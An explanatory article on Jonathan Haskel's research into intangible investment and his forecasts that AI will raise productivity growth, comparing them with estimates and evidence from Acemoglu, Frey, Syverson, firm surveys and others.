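# Jonathan Haskel on whether AI will raise productivity growth

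## What is intangible investment, and how did Haskel first connect it with AI?

Jonathan Haskel is a professor of economics at Imperial College Business School in London. He studies productivity, especially what firms spend on software, data, research, design, training and organisation. He was an external member of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, from September 2018 to August 2024, according to the Bank of England's biographical page, *Jonathan Haskel*. He wrote two books for general readers with Stian Westlake, who became chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society. *Capitalism without Capital* (2017) describes the shift of business investment towards non-physical assets, and *Restarting the Future* (2022) argues that finance, planning and competition rules have not adapted to it. He has done most of his research on the subject with Carol Corrado, Cecilia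 Jona-Lasinio and, more recently, Filippo Bontadini.

Haskel's view of AI grew out of that research. He treats AI as something firms invest in, together with the data, skills and reorganisation that make it useful, and he expects this investment to raise productivity. Since 2025 he has come to expect a larger and faster effect, but his explanation of how AI will raise productivity has changed little.

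### Growth accounting and what counts as investment

Labour productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour worked. Some of it comes from capital deepening, a rise in the amount of capital used per hour. Some comes from growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. This is the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it includes the effects of better methods and freely copied ideas, along with any errors in the data.

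Growth accounting splits labour productivity growth into these parts. Economists weight the growth of each kind of capital by its share of national income, on the assumption that in competitive markets the payment for an asset reflects what the asset adds to output. Take an invented economy where output per hour grows by 1.5% in a year. Buildings, vehicles and machines earn 25% of income, and their quantity per hour grows by 2%, which contributes 0.5 percentage points. Software, designs, brands and the like earn 15% of income and grow by 4% per hour, which contributes 0.6 points. The remaining 0.4 points are total factor productivity growth. (Real accounts also separate out changes in workers' skills and experience, and sometimes the movement of workers between industries.)

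Intangible investment is spending on lasting assets without physical form. In his lecture *Capitalism without capital*, which shares the first book's title, Haskel (2019) gave the example of a carmaker that writes its own navigation software. Each car uses up the steel that goes into it, but the same software can serve many cars over many years, so the software is a capital asset, like a factory.

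National statisticians have accepted only part of this argument. They count software, research and artistic originals as investment, but treat most spending on design, training, branding and reorganisation as a running cost. Corrado and the economists Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed a wider list of intangible investments in 2005, which Haskel's group uses. *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2024) puts intangible investment at 17.7% of US market-sector value added in 2011-19, compared with 10.1% for tangible investment.

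### Four properties, and what they mean for a firm adopting AI

Haskel and Westlake argue that intangible assets differ from buildings and machines in four ways: scalability, sunk costs, spillovers and synergies. Haskel's 2019 examples came from coffee shops, haulage and phones, but they also apply fairly easily to AI.

Starbucks's operating manual is scalable because, once the company has written it in Chinese, it can use it in all its shops in China. A retailer can likewise run a good AI system for forecasting demand in all its branches, so a chain of 500 shops has far more reason to build one than a single shop does. AI is slightly less scalable than a manual because each use takes computing power.

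Sunk costs are costs a firm cannot recover if it changes its mind. Haskel pointed out that when a logistics company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the vans and warehouses but will struggle to find a buyer for its specialised software. A firm that spends a year fitting an AI system to its own records and procedures faces the same problem. If the project fails, there is little left to sell, so a bank that wants collateral has little to lend against. The firm probably has to pay from its own profits or find investors willing to share the risk, and a cautious firm may prefer to wait.

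Spillovers give businesses another reason to wait, because they can often benefit from intangible investments that others have made. After Apple released the iPhone, almost every smartphone began to look like one. If an insurer works out how to handle claims with AI, its rivals may soon do the same without having paid for the failed attempts, which weakens the insurer's reason to go first. This copying benefits the economy as a whole, and the gain appears in the growth accounts as total factor productivity because the rivals did not pay for the idea.

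Synergies matter most for Haskel's argument about AI. Ideas are often worth more together than apart. His business example is Walmart, which in the 1990s used computers and software to reorganise its supply chains and lower its prices, where computers alone would have done much less. In *Restarting the Future* (2022), a Productivity Institute podcast episode about the second book, Westlake said it was almost as if intangible assets were "multiplicatively valuable".

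If the value of assets multiplies in this way, lacking any one of them sharply reduces the value of the others. Suppose a factory buys software that predicts which machine will break down next. The software needs records of past breakdowns, and if the factory never kept any, the predictions will be poor. Technicians also have to know when to trust a warning, and someone has to be free to change the maintenance schedule, or even a correct prediction won't help. Data, skills and reorganisation are complements to the software, meaning that each raises the return on the others. A firm that buys only the software may see almost no gain, but it would be wrong to conclude that the software is useless.

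Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2024) note in *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data* that economists had modelled training and organisational change as complements to information technology long before the current wave of AI. The evidence across whole industries is thinner. Van Ark and colleagues looked for extra total factor productivity growth in industries that had built up intangible capital, and found weak and mixed results. They saw some signs of a gain from combining assets such as branding, training and organisation with physical equipment. They call the analysis preliminary, and their data stop in 2019.

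### How much of recent growth came from intangibles?

In September 2025 someone asked Haskel whether a slowdown in intangible capital deepening would matter much for productivity. He answered in a blog post, *How important are intangibles in accounting for productivity growth?* (2025), that intangible capital deepening was "much the most important contributor" to labour productivity growth in 2011-19. His figures covered the United States, the United Kingdom and nine EU countries: France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Finland. He left out agriculture, mining, utilities, construction, defence, education and health because statisticians measure them badly or they are mostly in the public sector.

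Van Ark and colleagues published accounts for the same years and countries, from the same database. They also included farming, mining, utilities and construction, which Haskel left out.

| Percentage points a year, 2011-19 | United States | United Kingdom | Nine EU countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Intangible capital deepening | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
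| Tangible capital deepening | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Workers' skills and experience | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, Haskel is clearly right about the United States and Britain, where intangibles account for about half of growth. In the EU group, intangibles contribute about as much as improvements in the workforce, which are very slightly ahead before rounding.

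Bontadini and colleagues used a longer period, 2008-19, which includes the financial crisis. Intangible capital deepening contributed 0.79 points of 1.49 in the United States, 0.46 of 0.82 in a slightly different group of nine EU countries, and 0.41 of 0.50 in the United Kingdom, where total factor productivity was falling. Japan was the exception, with intangibles contributing only 0.15 points of 0.81 and total factor productivity more than twice as much.

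Intangibles ranked first largely because the other contributions to growth shrank. In the United States, on van Ark and colleagues' figures, intangibles contributed 0.7 points a year in 1996-2007 and 0.6 in 2011-19. Between the same periods, the contribution of tangible capital deepening fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of total factor productivity from 1.0 to 0.2. Growth accounts also don't establish causes, since a firm may buy more software because business is already going well. Still, Haskel looked for AI among the intangibles because their contribution to growth had held up.

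### The 2021 paper

Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio applied the framework to AI in *Artificial intelligence and productivity* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The AI they had in mind was image recognition, spam filters and product recommendations, so the paper is now best read as history. They began by asking why productivity growth had slowed nearly everywhere even though the technology seemed to be accelerating.

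They proposed treating AI as a bundle of hardware, software and databases. They argued that facial recognition had improved because faster computers were running better software over larger collections of images. Official statistics capture the computers and most of the software. Under international accounting rules, however, the value of a database includes the program that manages it and the cost of formatting its contents, but not the data themselves. Earlier work by Haskel with Harald Edquist and Peter Goodridge suggested that in most European countries the official figures for software and databases covered perhaps 55% of the employment that goes into building up data, and left out most of the rest.

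Missing investment can distort measured productivity in both directions. Corrado and colleagues explain this with a bank that employs guards, owns a vault and also writes an app for its customers. If statisticians ignore the app, they understate what the bank produces. They also overlook the code as an asset the bank uses. In the paper's equation, measured total factor productivity growth equals:

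- true total factor productivity growth,
- minus the share of missing intangible investment in output, times the gap between its growth and that of measured output,
- plus the income share of the missing intangible capital, times the growth of that capital,
- plus a correction for the errors this causes in the income shares of labour and tangible capital.

Suppose the missing investment is 10% of output and suddenly grows by 12% a year while measured output grows by 2%. Measured productivity growth is then 1 percentage point too low. Some years later, the investment is growing no faster than output, but the accumulated stock earns 10% of income and is growing by 5% a year, so measured productivity growth is half a point too high. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, and thought it might explain why AI had not yet shown up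 in the statistics.

To test the idea, Corrado and colleagues compared productivity growth with and without the missing intangibles, using data from 1995 to 2017 for most private business outside farming in the United States and ten European countries. They found plenty of missing investment but barely any J-curve. In Europe the distortion was at most about 0.2 percentage points a year and had no trend. There was a hint of one in the US, where official methods overstated growth by almost 0.4 points a year in the mid-2000s and understated it by about 0.2 points in 2011, after which the error moved back toward overstatement. The understatement was too small and too brief to explain the long slowdown after the financial crisis.

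They attribute the short dip to depreciation. Intangible assets lose value quickly, at an assumed 31.5% a year for software and data and 40% for training and organisation, against about 12% for machinery, so they have to earn back their cost quickly. If investors want a 5% return, £100 of software must bring in about £36 in its first year, and £100 of machinery only £17. A burst of unmeasured investment therefore soon produces large unmeasured earnings, which push measured productivity back up.

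This is limited evidence about AI, as Corrado and colleagues acknowledged. They had no separate series for AI investment, so they tested the effect of all missing intangibles together. Firms did much of their AI work for their own use, which surveys hardly detect. The wave of investment might also have been too recent to show in data that ended in 2017. Corrado and colleagues had also borrowed their depreciation rates from older kinds of intangible. If AI assets last longer than ordinary software, the dip would be deeper and the recovery slower. The paper gave Haskel a way to fit AI into the national accounts, but no estimate of how much AI would add to growth.

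Three years later, he still had not settled that question. In 2024, while still on the Monetary Policy Committee, he gave an interview to Filippo Gaddo for the Society of Professional Economists (SPE). According to SPE's summary, Haskel was "quite positive" about the future of the intangible economy. The two men also discussed whether AI could become a true general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further innovation, as steam and electricity did. By April 2025 he was taking that label as his starting point, as shown by the subtitle of *AI and Productivity* (Haskel, 2025), his keynote at the European Central Bank.

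## Why does Haskel expect AI to raise productivity more than steam or early computers did?

In the ECB talk, Haskel argued that even technologies that improve quickly can add little to productivity growth at first because they start as a small part of the economy. Steam power, also a general-purpose technology, added almost nothing to Britain's productivity growth in its first forty years. He argued that AI is different because it improves software and other intangibles, which already make up a large part of the economy.

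### The arithmetic of steam and computing

A new technology raises labour productivity growth through a production effect and a use effect. The production effect comes from making the technology more efficiently. It equals total factor productivity growth in the industry that makes the technology, multiplied by that industry's share of total output. The use effect comes from the rest of the economy using more of the technology. It is ordinary capital deepening, weighted by the share of income that the new capital earns.

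Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, did this sum for steam. (The colleagues are Haskel and Jona-Lasinio.) Between 1760 and 1800, total factor productivity in making steam engines grew by about 3% a year, but the industry's share of output was only 0.2%. Steam capital per hour grew by 4% a year and earned 0.1% of income. The contribution to growth was therefore

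(3 × 0.002) + (4 × 0.001) = 0.01 percentage points a year.

By 1830-60, when the railways were spreading, the shares had risen to 3.4% and 0.85%, and steam contributed 0.29 points a year. Computing and communications technology began from a stronger position. In 1973-95, before the internet boom, it contributed 0.67 points a year, with a production share of 1.4% and an income share of 3.3%.

Producing and delivering software now makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam-engine production didn't reach that share until the 1860s, a century after steam engines appeared. Production of all intangibles makes up 10-15% of GDP. Productivity growth of 3% in an industry with a 4% share adds 0.12 percentage points a year, twenty times what steam added in its early days. Steam also needed new railway lines and ports, while a firm can often get AI as an update to software it already has.

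This comparison favors AI in one respect, because the steam shares cover only steam engines, while the 4% covers all software, much of which has little to do with AI. In 2022, US companies' own spending on AI research was about an eighth of their spending on software research. The 4% is the right share to use only if AI changes how people make nearly all software.

Computing was not only a bigger industry than steam but also improved faster. In the ECB talk, Haskel put total factor productivity growth at 22% a year in computing and 3% a year in steam. A large industry that improves slowly adds little to productivity growth, so he also needs a reason to think that AI will make the production of intangibles improve faster.

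### Hybrid corn and the method of innovation

Haskel expects this because he sees AI as an innovation in the method of innovation, meaning an advance that raises productivity in creating new knowledge. The standard example is hybrid corn. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1957 that it was a method of breeding better corn for particular places, not a single improved variety. Breeders could use the method repeatedly to produce new varieties.

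Hybrid corn was of little use outside agriculture, so it wasn't a general-purpose technology. Steam and electricity spread almost everywhere but, in this classification, did not make invention more productive. Bontadini and colleagues, following earlier work by other economists, class modern AI as both a general-purpose technology and one that makes invention more productive. In April 2025, Haskel presented hybrid corn as a general-purpose technology in agriculture, though he already described AI as "an innovation in innovation". He now thinks both labels apply to AI, he writes on his web page *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026).

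But they also put computing in both categories, so the labels alone give no reason to expect more from AI than from computers. The case has to depend on how large the affected industries are and how fast they are improving.

The change in method is easiest to see in software. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it relied on rules that programmers wrote with advice from grandmasters. Nobody could write such rules for recognising a face. With machine learning, a computer works out the rules from a large set of examples, so programmers can produce software they couldn't write before. Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI also helps people produce marketing, designs and logistics systems, which is why they write "innovation" instead of the older term "invention".

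Both effects can occur in a supermarket chain. Its programmers belong to what Haskel calls the upstream sector, the part of the economy that produces intangible assets, even though they work for a retailer. If AI lets them write a stock-control system in half the time, the saving is a production effect. If cheaper software then leads the chain to install better systems in every branch, the extra output per hour in the branches is a use effect.

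At the firms that develop AI, progress can feed itself, because programmers use AI to build better AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues compare this to a flywheel in *Is Software Eating the World?* (preliminary draft, April 2026), in which better tools lower the cost of the next tools, and developers then use more of them. They expect other firms to respond more slowly because they have to reorganise their work first.

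### The forecast of 1 point for America and 0.3 for Europe

The long-run forecast in the September 2025 paper adapts a model by the economist Nicholas Oulton. In simplified symbols, the extra labour productivity growth each year is

(N × A) + (R ÷ L) × A

where:

- N is the upstream sector's share of output,
- R is the share of income earned by intangible capital,
- L is the share of income earned by labour,
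- A is the upstream advantage, the number of percentage points by which total factor productivity grows faster upstream than elsewhere.

N × A is the production effect, and the rest is the use effect. When upstream productivity grows A points faster, the price of intangibles relative to other goods falls by about A per cent a year, and firms accumulate them that much faster. This adds R × A to growth. The extra output funds more investment of every kind, which raises output again. Dividing by L adds up all these rounds.

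For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues set N and R at 0.15, A at 2.5 and L at 0.6:

(0.15 × 2.5) + (0.15 ÷ 0.6) × 2.5 = 0.375 + 0.625 = 1.0 percentage point a year.

That is a large gain. If output per hour would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, the gain would raise that to 2.5%. After twenty years, output per hour would be 64% higher instead of 35%. For Europe, they use a share of 0.10 and an advantage of 1 point, which gives 0.10 + 0.17, or about 0.3 points a year.

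The shares start from current intangible investment, which is about 18% of market-sector output in the United States and 14% in Europe. Bontadini and colleagues lower both figures because AI might make programming or marketing analysis cheaper without a matching rise in demand, which would shrink the upstream sector's share of the economy. They set N and R equal because, in theory, the two are close when assets lose value quickly, as intangibles do. A country that imported all its intangibles would have no production effect and would lose roughly 40% of the gain.

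The American advantage of 2.5 points comes from software. In 2012-17, total factor productivity in the US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in nonfarm business as a whole. In 2017-24 the gap was 4.7 points. Bontadini and colleagues assume that generative AI caused the 2.6-point increase, which they round down to 2.5. They chose 1 point for Europe because its past upstream advantage seemed smaller. The labour share affects the results much less. Changing it to 0.55 or 0.65 moves the American result only to 1.06 or 0.95.

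Other plausible values for the share and the advantage give very different answers, as their results show:

| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Advantage of 0.5 | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of 2.5 | Advantage of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream share of 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Upstream share of 10% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Upstream share of 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

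The least secure step is extending the result for software to other kinds of work. Bontadini and colleagues measured the acceleration in industries that make up about 6% of US nonfarm business, then applied it to an upstream sector with a 15% share, which also produces designs, brands, training and new ways of organising work. If AI speeds up only software production, a 5% share is more accurate and the US gain falls to 0.33 points.

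They have one check on the wider figure. In 2019-22, the price of all intangibles fell by about 2.5 points a year relative to other US business output, which matches the advantage they assume. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the 2.5 points include any fall that would have happened without AI, while the 2.6 points for software are an increase on an earlier trend.

The forecast also has no date. The formula describes an economy that has finished adjusting, and Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot show how long the adjustment takes. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* the following May. Its abstract gave their results for recent US growth but no long-run forecast.

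### How much did the forecast rise during 2025?

At the ECB in April 2025, Haskel gave a "provisional conservative estimate" of 0.24 percentage points a year. This estimate was for the near term, so his forecast five months later, which was four times as high, was not a revision of it. He had compared US information services in 2010-14 and 2015-19, when firms were taking up big data methods, and found that the contribution to labour productivity growth rose by 0.12 points a year. He then doubled that figure for AI.

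His long-run figures in the same talk were already much higher. An upstream advantage of 2 points gave 0.3-0.6 points a year, and an advantage of 5 points gave 0.7-1.4. The September paper is most fairly compared with his worked example, which used a 10% share and a 2-point advantage and came to 0.56. The paper used nearly the same formula with a 15% share and a 2.5-point advantage. Haskel became more optimistic about the long run, but his central case less than doubled.

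### Why is Acemoglu's estimate so much lower?

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known source of low forecasts. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made a task-based estimate, which starts from the share of work tasks that AI can do profitably and the cost saved on each. Haskel summarised the calculation in his ECB talk:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0062.

Acemoglu assumes that labour earns about half of income, AI could affect 20% of tasks, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, and each automated task would cost 27% less. Multiplying these figures gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.6% over ten years, or 0.06% a year. Haskel's forecast is higher partly because it is for labour productivity, which includes the capital deepening that follows. But Bontadini and colleagues put Acemoglu's figure for labour productivity at 0.12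 percentage points a year, far below their own figure of 1 point.

The task method can also give higher numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but assumed that AI could affect 60% of tasks, that half of these would be profitable to automate and that each would cost 40% less. They estimated 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula and got between 0.12 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030, depending on the scenario.

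Acemoglu and Haskel both multiply an improvement by the share of the economy it affects, but they differ over whether the improvement continues. Acemoglu estimates the gain from automating a fixed set of tasks over ten years, and the gain is complete once firms have automated them. In Haskel's model, the upstream sector keeps improving faster than the rest of the economy, so growth stays higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), like Acemoglu, forecasts a temporary boost. Growth returns almost to its old trend after firms have adopted the technology, and GDP in 2075 is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI. An extra percentage point of growth every year would raise GDP by more than that within four years.

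Baily, Byrne and colleagues give Haskel some independent support in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026). They distinguish innovations that stop raising growth once everyone has adopted them from those with long-lasting effects, and find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is the second kind. They also warn that the contribution of earlier digital technology may be fading. If so, generative AI will partly replace that lost growth, and total productivity growth will rise by less than AI contributes.

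Haskel also draws on the data behind the task estimates. Researchers led by Tyna Eloundou classified tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Their broader measure includes tasks where that saving would need "additional software" built on top of the model, such as a program that summarises past cases for a law firm. Since software counts as capital, Bontadini and colleagues argue that these task estimates already assume a wave of investment, which growth accounting would record as capital deepening.

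This is a good reason to see the two methods as partly describing the same event, and not to add their results together. It doesn't show that firms will build the software, or that the software will keep improving afterward.

### Can people check AI's work quickly enough?

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies technology and work, doubts that AI will match even the short productivity boom that computers brought around the year 2000. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and that people could mostly rely on the results. AI produces whole pieces of work, such as legal drafts and computer code, and its mistakes can look convincing. Someone has to check the work, and that person needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work the "verification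 tax".

He cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, and a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what programmers can do with AI now. Frey's more general point, that AI helps most where mistakes do little harm and results are easy to test, is less out of date.

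Software often meets that description, but the productivity figures behind Haskel's 2.5 points already include the hours developers spend testing it. The objection is stronger against extending those figures to other intangibles, because a company may need years to learn whether a new brand or management structure was a good idea, while a programmer can run a test in seconds.

Checking could also stop the gains from continuing, which matters more to Haskel's forecast than a one-off reduction would. If a job takes eight hours to draft and two to check, and AI halves the drafting time every year, the total falls from ten hours to six, then four, then three, but it can never fall below two unless checking also gets faster. In their April 2026 draft, Bontadini, Haskel and their colleagues accept the general point, noting that even steep falls in the price of AI may raise output only modestly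 if AI spreads through tasks that were not holding production back.

Research scientists offer a partial test, since their work is about as close to pure knowledge production as any. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it into more research. But about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

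Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a *Scientific American* report on the study. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking still has more than five left, so what Frey calls a tax seems to reduce the saving but often leaves most of it. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

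The growing backlog is a bigger problem for Haskel. A laboratory that produces twice as many hypotheses but can run no more experiments hasn't doubled its output of knowledge. Even so, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these respondents already use the product, and the study also points out that faster work on some tasks may achieve little if others remain slow.

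Haskel's forecast leaves out how AI might transform science, which could produce much larger gains. In his ECB talk he pointed out that Acemoglu had chosen not to consider this, but the September paper doesn't consider it either. The upstream sector in its model produces commercial knowledge, and the model treats basic discoveries from universities and government laboratories as given. AI-enabled breakthroughs in medicine or other sciences would add to the gains he forecasts.

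Such breakthroughs have now happened in mathematics. The physicist Matthew Schwartz points to AI solutions of longstanding problems, although he adds in *Claude-shaped science* (2026) that many academics who try the same models in their own work feel a disconnect. These breakthroughs make the omission more serious than it seemed in 2025 and suggest that the forecast could be too low. But mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. A theorem also raises output per hour only after someone uses it to make a better product or a cheaper process.

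## Do the gains already show in the statistics, or must they wait for other investment?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Bontadini and colleagues argued in their September 2025 paper that AI is already visible in the American statistics. This claim is separate from their long-run forecast. It comes from growth accounts for software, so the main difficulty is working out how much of software's contribution to growth was due to AI.

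### Software's share of US growth

The accounts start from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity data for nonfarm business. For the production effect, Bontadini and colleagues used three industry groups: publishing, data and cloud services, and computer systems design. Publishing includes newspapers because the official data don't separate them from software publishers.

For the use effect, they counted software capital in every industry. This includes programs that firms buy or write for themselves, and research on software, even when it is part of another project, such as a carmaker's work on self-driving. The research series, which they built from surveys of company spending, grew by 15.5% a year from 2017 to 2023.

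The detailed results come from Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*:

| US nonfarm business, per year | 2012-17 | 2017-24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity growth (%) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Software's total contribution (points) | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Production effect | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Use effect within the software industries | 0.11 | 0.24 |
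| Use effect in all other industries | 0.18 | 0.43 |

In 2017-24, the software industries produced 6.3% of output and their total factor productivity grew by 5.6% a year. Software capital earned 6.9% of income and grew by 9.8% a year per hour worked. The contribution was therefore

(0.063 × 5.6) + (0.069 × 9.8) = about 1 percentage point a year.

Software accounted for half of labour productivity growth and half of the 1.2-point acceleration. But 0.59 of the 1.02 points came from the software industries themselves. The other industries, which produce about 94% of output, contributed the remaining 0.43 points by using software.

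Part of the use effect also depends on growth accounting's assumption that capital earns a competitive return. If a company spends heavily on software research that leads nowhere, the accounts still record a contribution from that research, and measured total factor productivity is correspondingly lower. Software research supplied 0.35 points of the 0.67-point use effect in 2017-24, so the result is more reliable as a record of investment than as evidence that all of it paid off.

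### How much of this was AI?

Software was raising productivity long before modern AI. An earlier study by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that growth in software capital added 0.27 points a year to productivity growth in 1996-99. *AI as Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, the slides for a conference talk by Corrado, Bontadini and colleagues (2025), credits AI with the full percentage point that software has contributed since 2017, which means counting even payroll programs as AI. The 0.6-point rise in software's contribution is a better starting figure, since it at least leaves out what software was already adding.

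The timing makes it hard to attribute even that rise to generative AI. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, after five of the seven years of growth in the second period. Bontadini and colleagues point out that Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The transformer probably did not change how most companies wrote software in 2018 or 2019. Companies were already using older forms of machine learning for tasks such as forecasting demand, so AI in the broad sense is a more plausible cause. Yet the long-run forecast assumes that generative AI caused the whole 2.6-point increase in the software industries' productivity advantage.

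A change in the data may also have contributed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis added a quality-adjusted index of cloud computing prices, starting in 2016. If the index shows prices falling faster than before, it raises the measured output of cloud companies, which belong to the software industries. The change came after most of the first period and before the second began. Bontadini and colleagues discuss the problem for comparisons between countries, but they don't estimate how much it affects their comparison over time.

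They say that establishing a definitive link between the acceleration and AI would need further research. In the abstract of the version published in May 2026, Bontadini and colleagues state more firmly that AI is already having a material effect on official productivity measures. The accounts are evidence of a large contribution from software, but they can't show how much of it would have happened without AI.

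### Do sector data and company surveys disagree?

Chad Syverson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, reviewed the American evidence in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group. He found that labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% a year from mid-2022. The faster growth began while AI investment was still small, so he doubts that AI was the only initial cause, though he thinks it may be contributing now. He also finds that slow growth continued until the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with AI lifting overall growth from 2017. Software's contribution could still have risen before the pandemic while other sources of growth weakened.

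Syverson then compared sectors and found that those using more AI had a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because it used little AI but its contribution rose sharply. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, though he warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit.

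Corrado and colleagues' slides, by contrast, list retail among the six leading sectors for adopting AI software, along with finance and manufacturing. All three reduced total factor productivity growth in 2018-23. The two comparisons cover different years and measure both productivity and AI use differently. For AI use, Syverson takes the share of firms that have adopted AI, weighted by employment, while the slides take spending on AI software. A few large retailers could spend heavily on AI while most shops use none. Neither comparison offers much evidence that AI had already raised productivity across the economy.

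Company executives report even smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

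This survey conflicts with Haskel's result less than it seems to. He counts all software, while the executives were judging AI alone. A survey of firms can also miss large gains confined to a few companies, and more than half of software's contribution came from a small group of industries. The survey does contradict a broad use effect from AI, in which ordinary firms already produce noticeably more because of it. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.25% in the United States.

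The Harvard economist Jason Furman is also unconvinced that AI has already had a significant effect on productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he calls the signs of gains "debatable and not large". *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article republished from The Economist, cites his earlier estimate that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. In November 2026 he put the boost to GDP from building data centres at about 0.3%, since most of the money goes on imports. Neither figure tests Haskel's accounts, because construction can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using the building.

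A more direct challenge is that the recent boom may not come from technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for working hours or for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. A restaurant that fills more tables with the same waiters raises its output per hour without any new technology. If the software industries were simply busier after 2017, that would likewise explain part of their productivity growth. This would weaken the production effect more than the use effect, which depends on how much software capital firms acquired.

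### The J-curve and the "rails"

Weak results so far could also mean that firms are still investing. To illustrate the productivity J-curve, suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle £10 million of business a year, or £100,000 each.

1. In the first year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the department around AI. The other 90 handle £9 million of business. Statisticians treat the redesign as a running cost, so measured output per employee falls to £90,000. In fact the ten have built an asset worth £1 million, and true output per employee is still £100,000.
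2. In the second year, all 100 return to ordinary work and handle £11.5 million with the new process. Measured output per employee jumps by 28%, from £90,000 to £115,000. The true rise is 15%.
3. Statisticians see no new capital, so they credit the gain to total factor productivity. But the redesigned process loses 40% of its value in a year and its owners want a 5% return, so £450,000 of the extra £1.5 million is payment for the investment. Only the other £1.05 million is a gain in total factor productivity.

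Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Rock found that, for earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity growth for well over a decade. Corrado and colleagues found barely any J-curve, but their data ended in 2017.

Haskel and his co-authors expect a shallower curve this time, because AI can run on the computers, internet connections and software that firms already have. Google and Microsoft have added generative AI to products that offices use every day. Bontadini and colleagues also point to fast adoption. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and the share of organisations reporting AI use rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024.

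The adoption figures are weak evidence because surveys differ so much in what they count as use. Baily and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of firms use AI and one by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% do. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot has adopted AI in one sense, but that is a much smaller change than the insurer's redesign.

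Still, since leaving the Bank of England in August 2024, Haskel has come to think that AI will spread faster than he once expected, Robinson reports in *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, an interview from February 2026. Haskel said the existing infrastructure means "it will come a bit quicker".

Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, argued for more patience in *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a speech he gave in Sheffield in May 2026. Steam took eight decades from James Watt's first engine to make a major contribution to growth, and electricity took four decades from Thomas Edison's first New York power station. Bailey accepts that the cycle of invention is now much shorter, with new AI models lasting only three or four months. But he thinks the largest gains come from new products and activities, which need further innovations. New technology can even prolong old methods at first, as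 it did in Sheffield, where early nineteenth-century innovations led to growth in the traditional craft industry.

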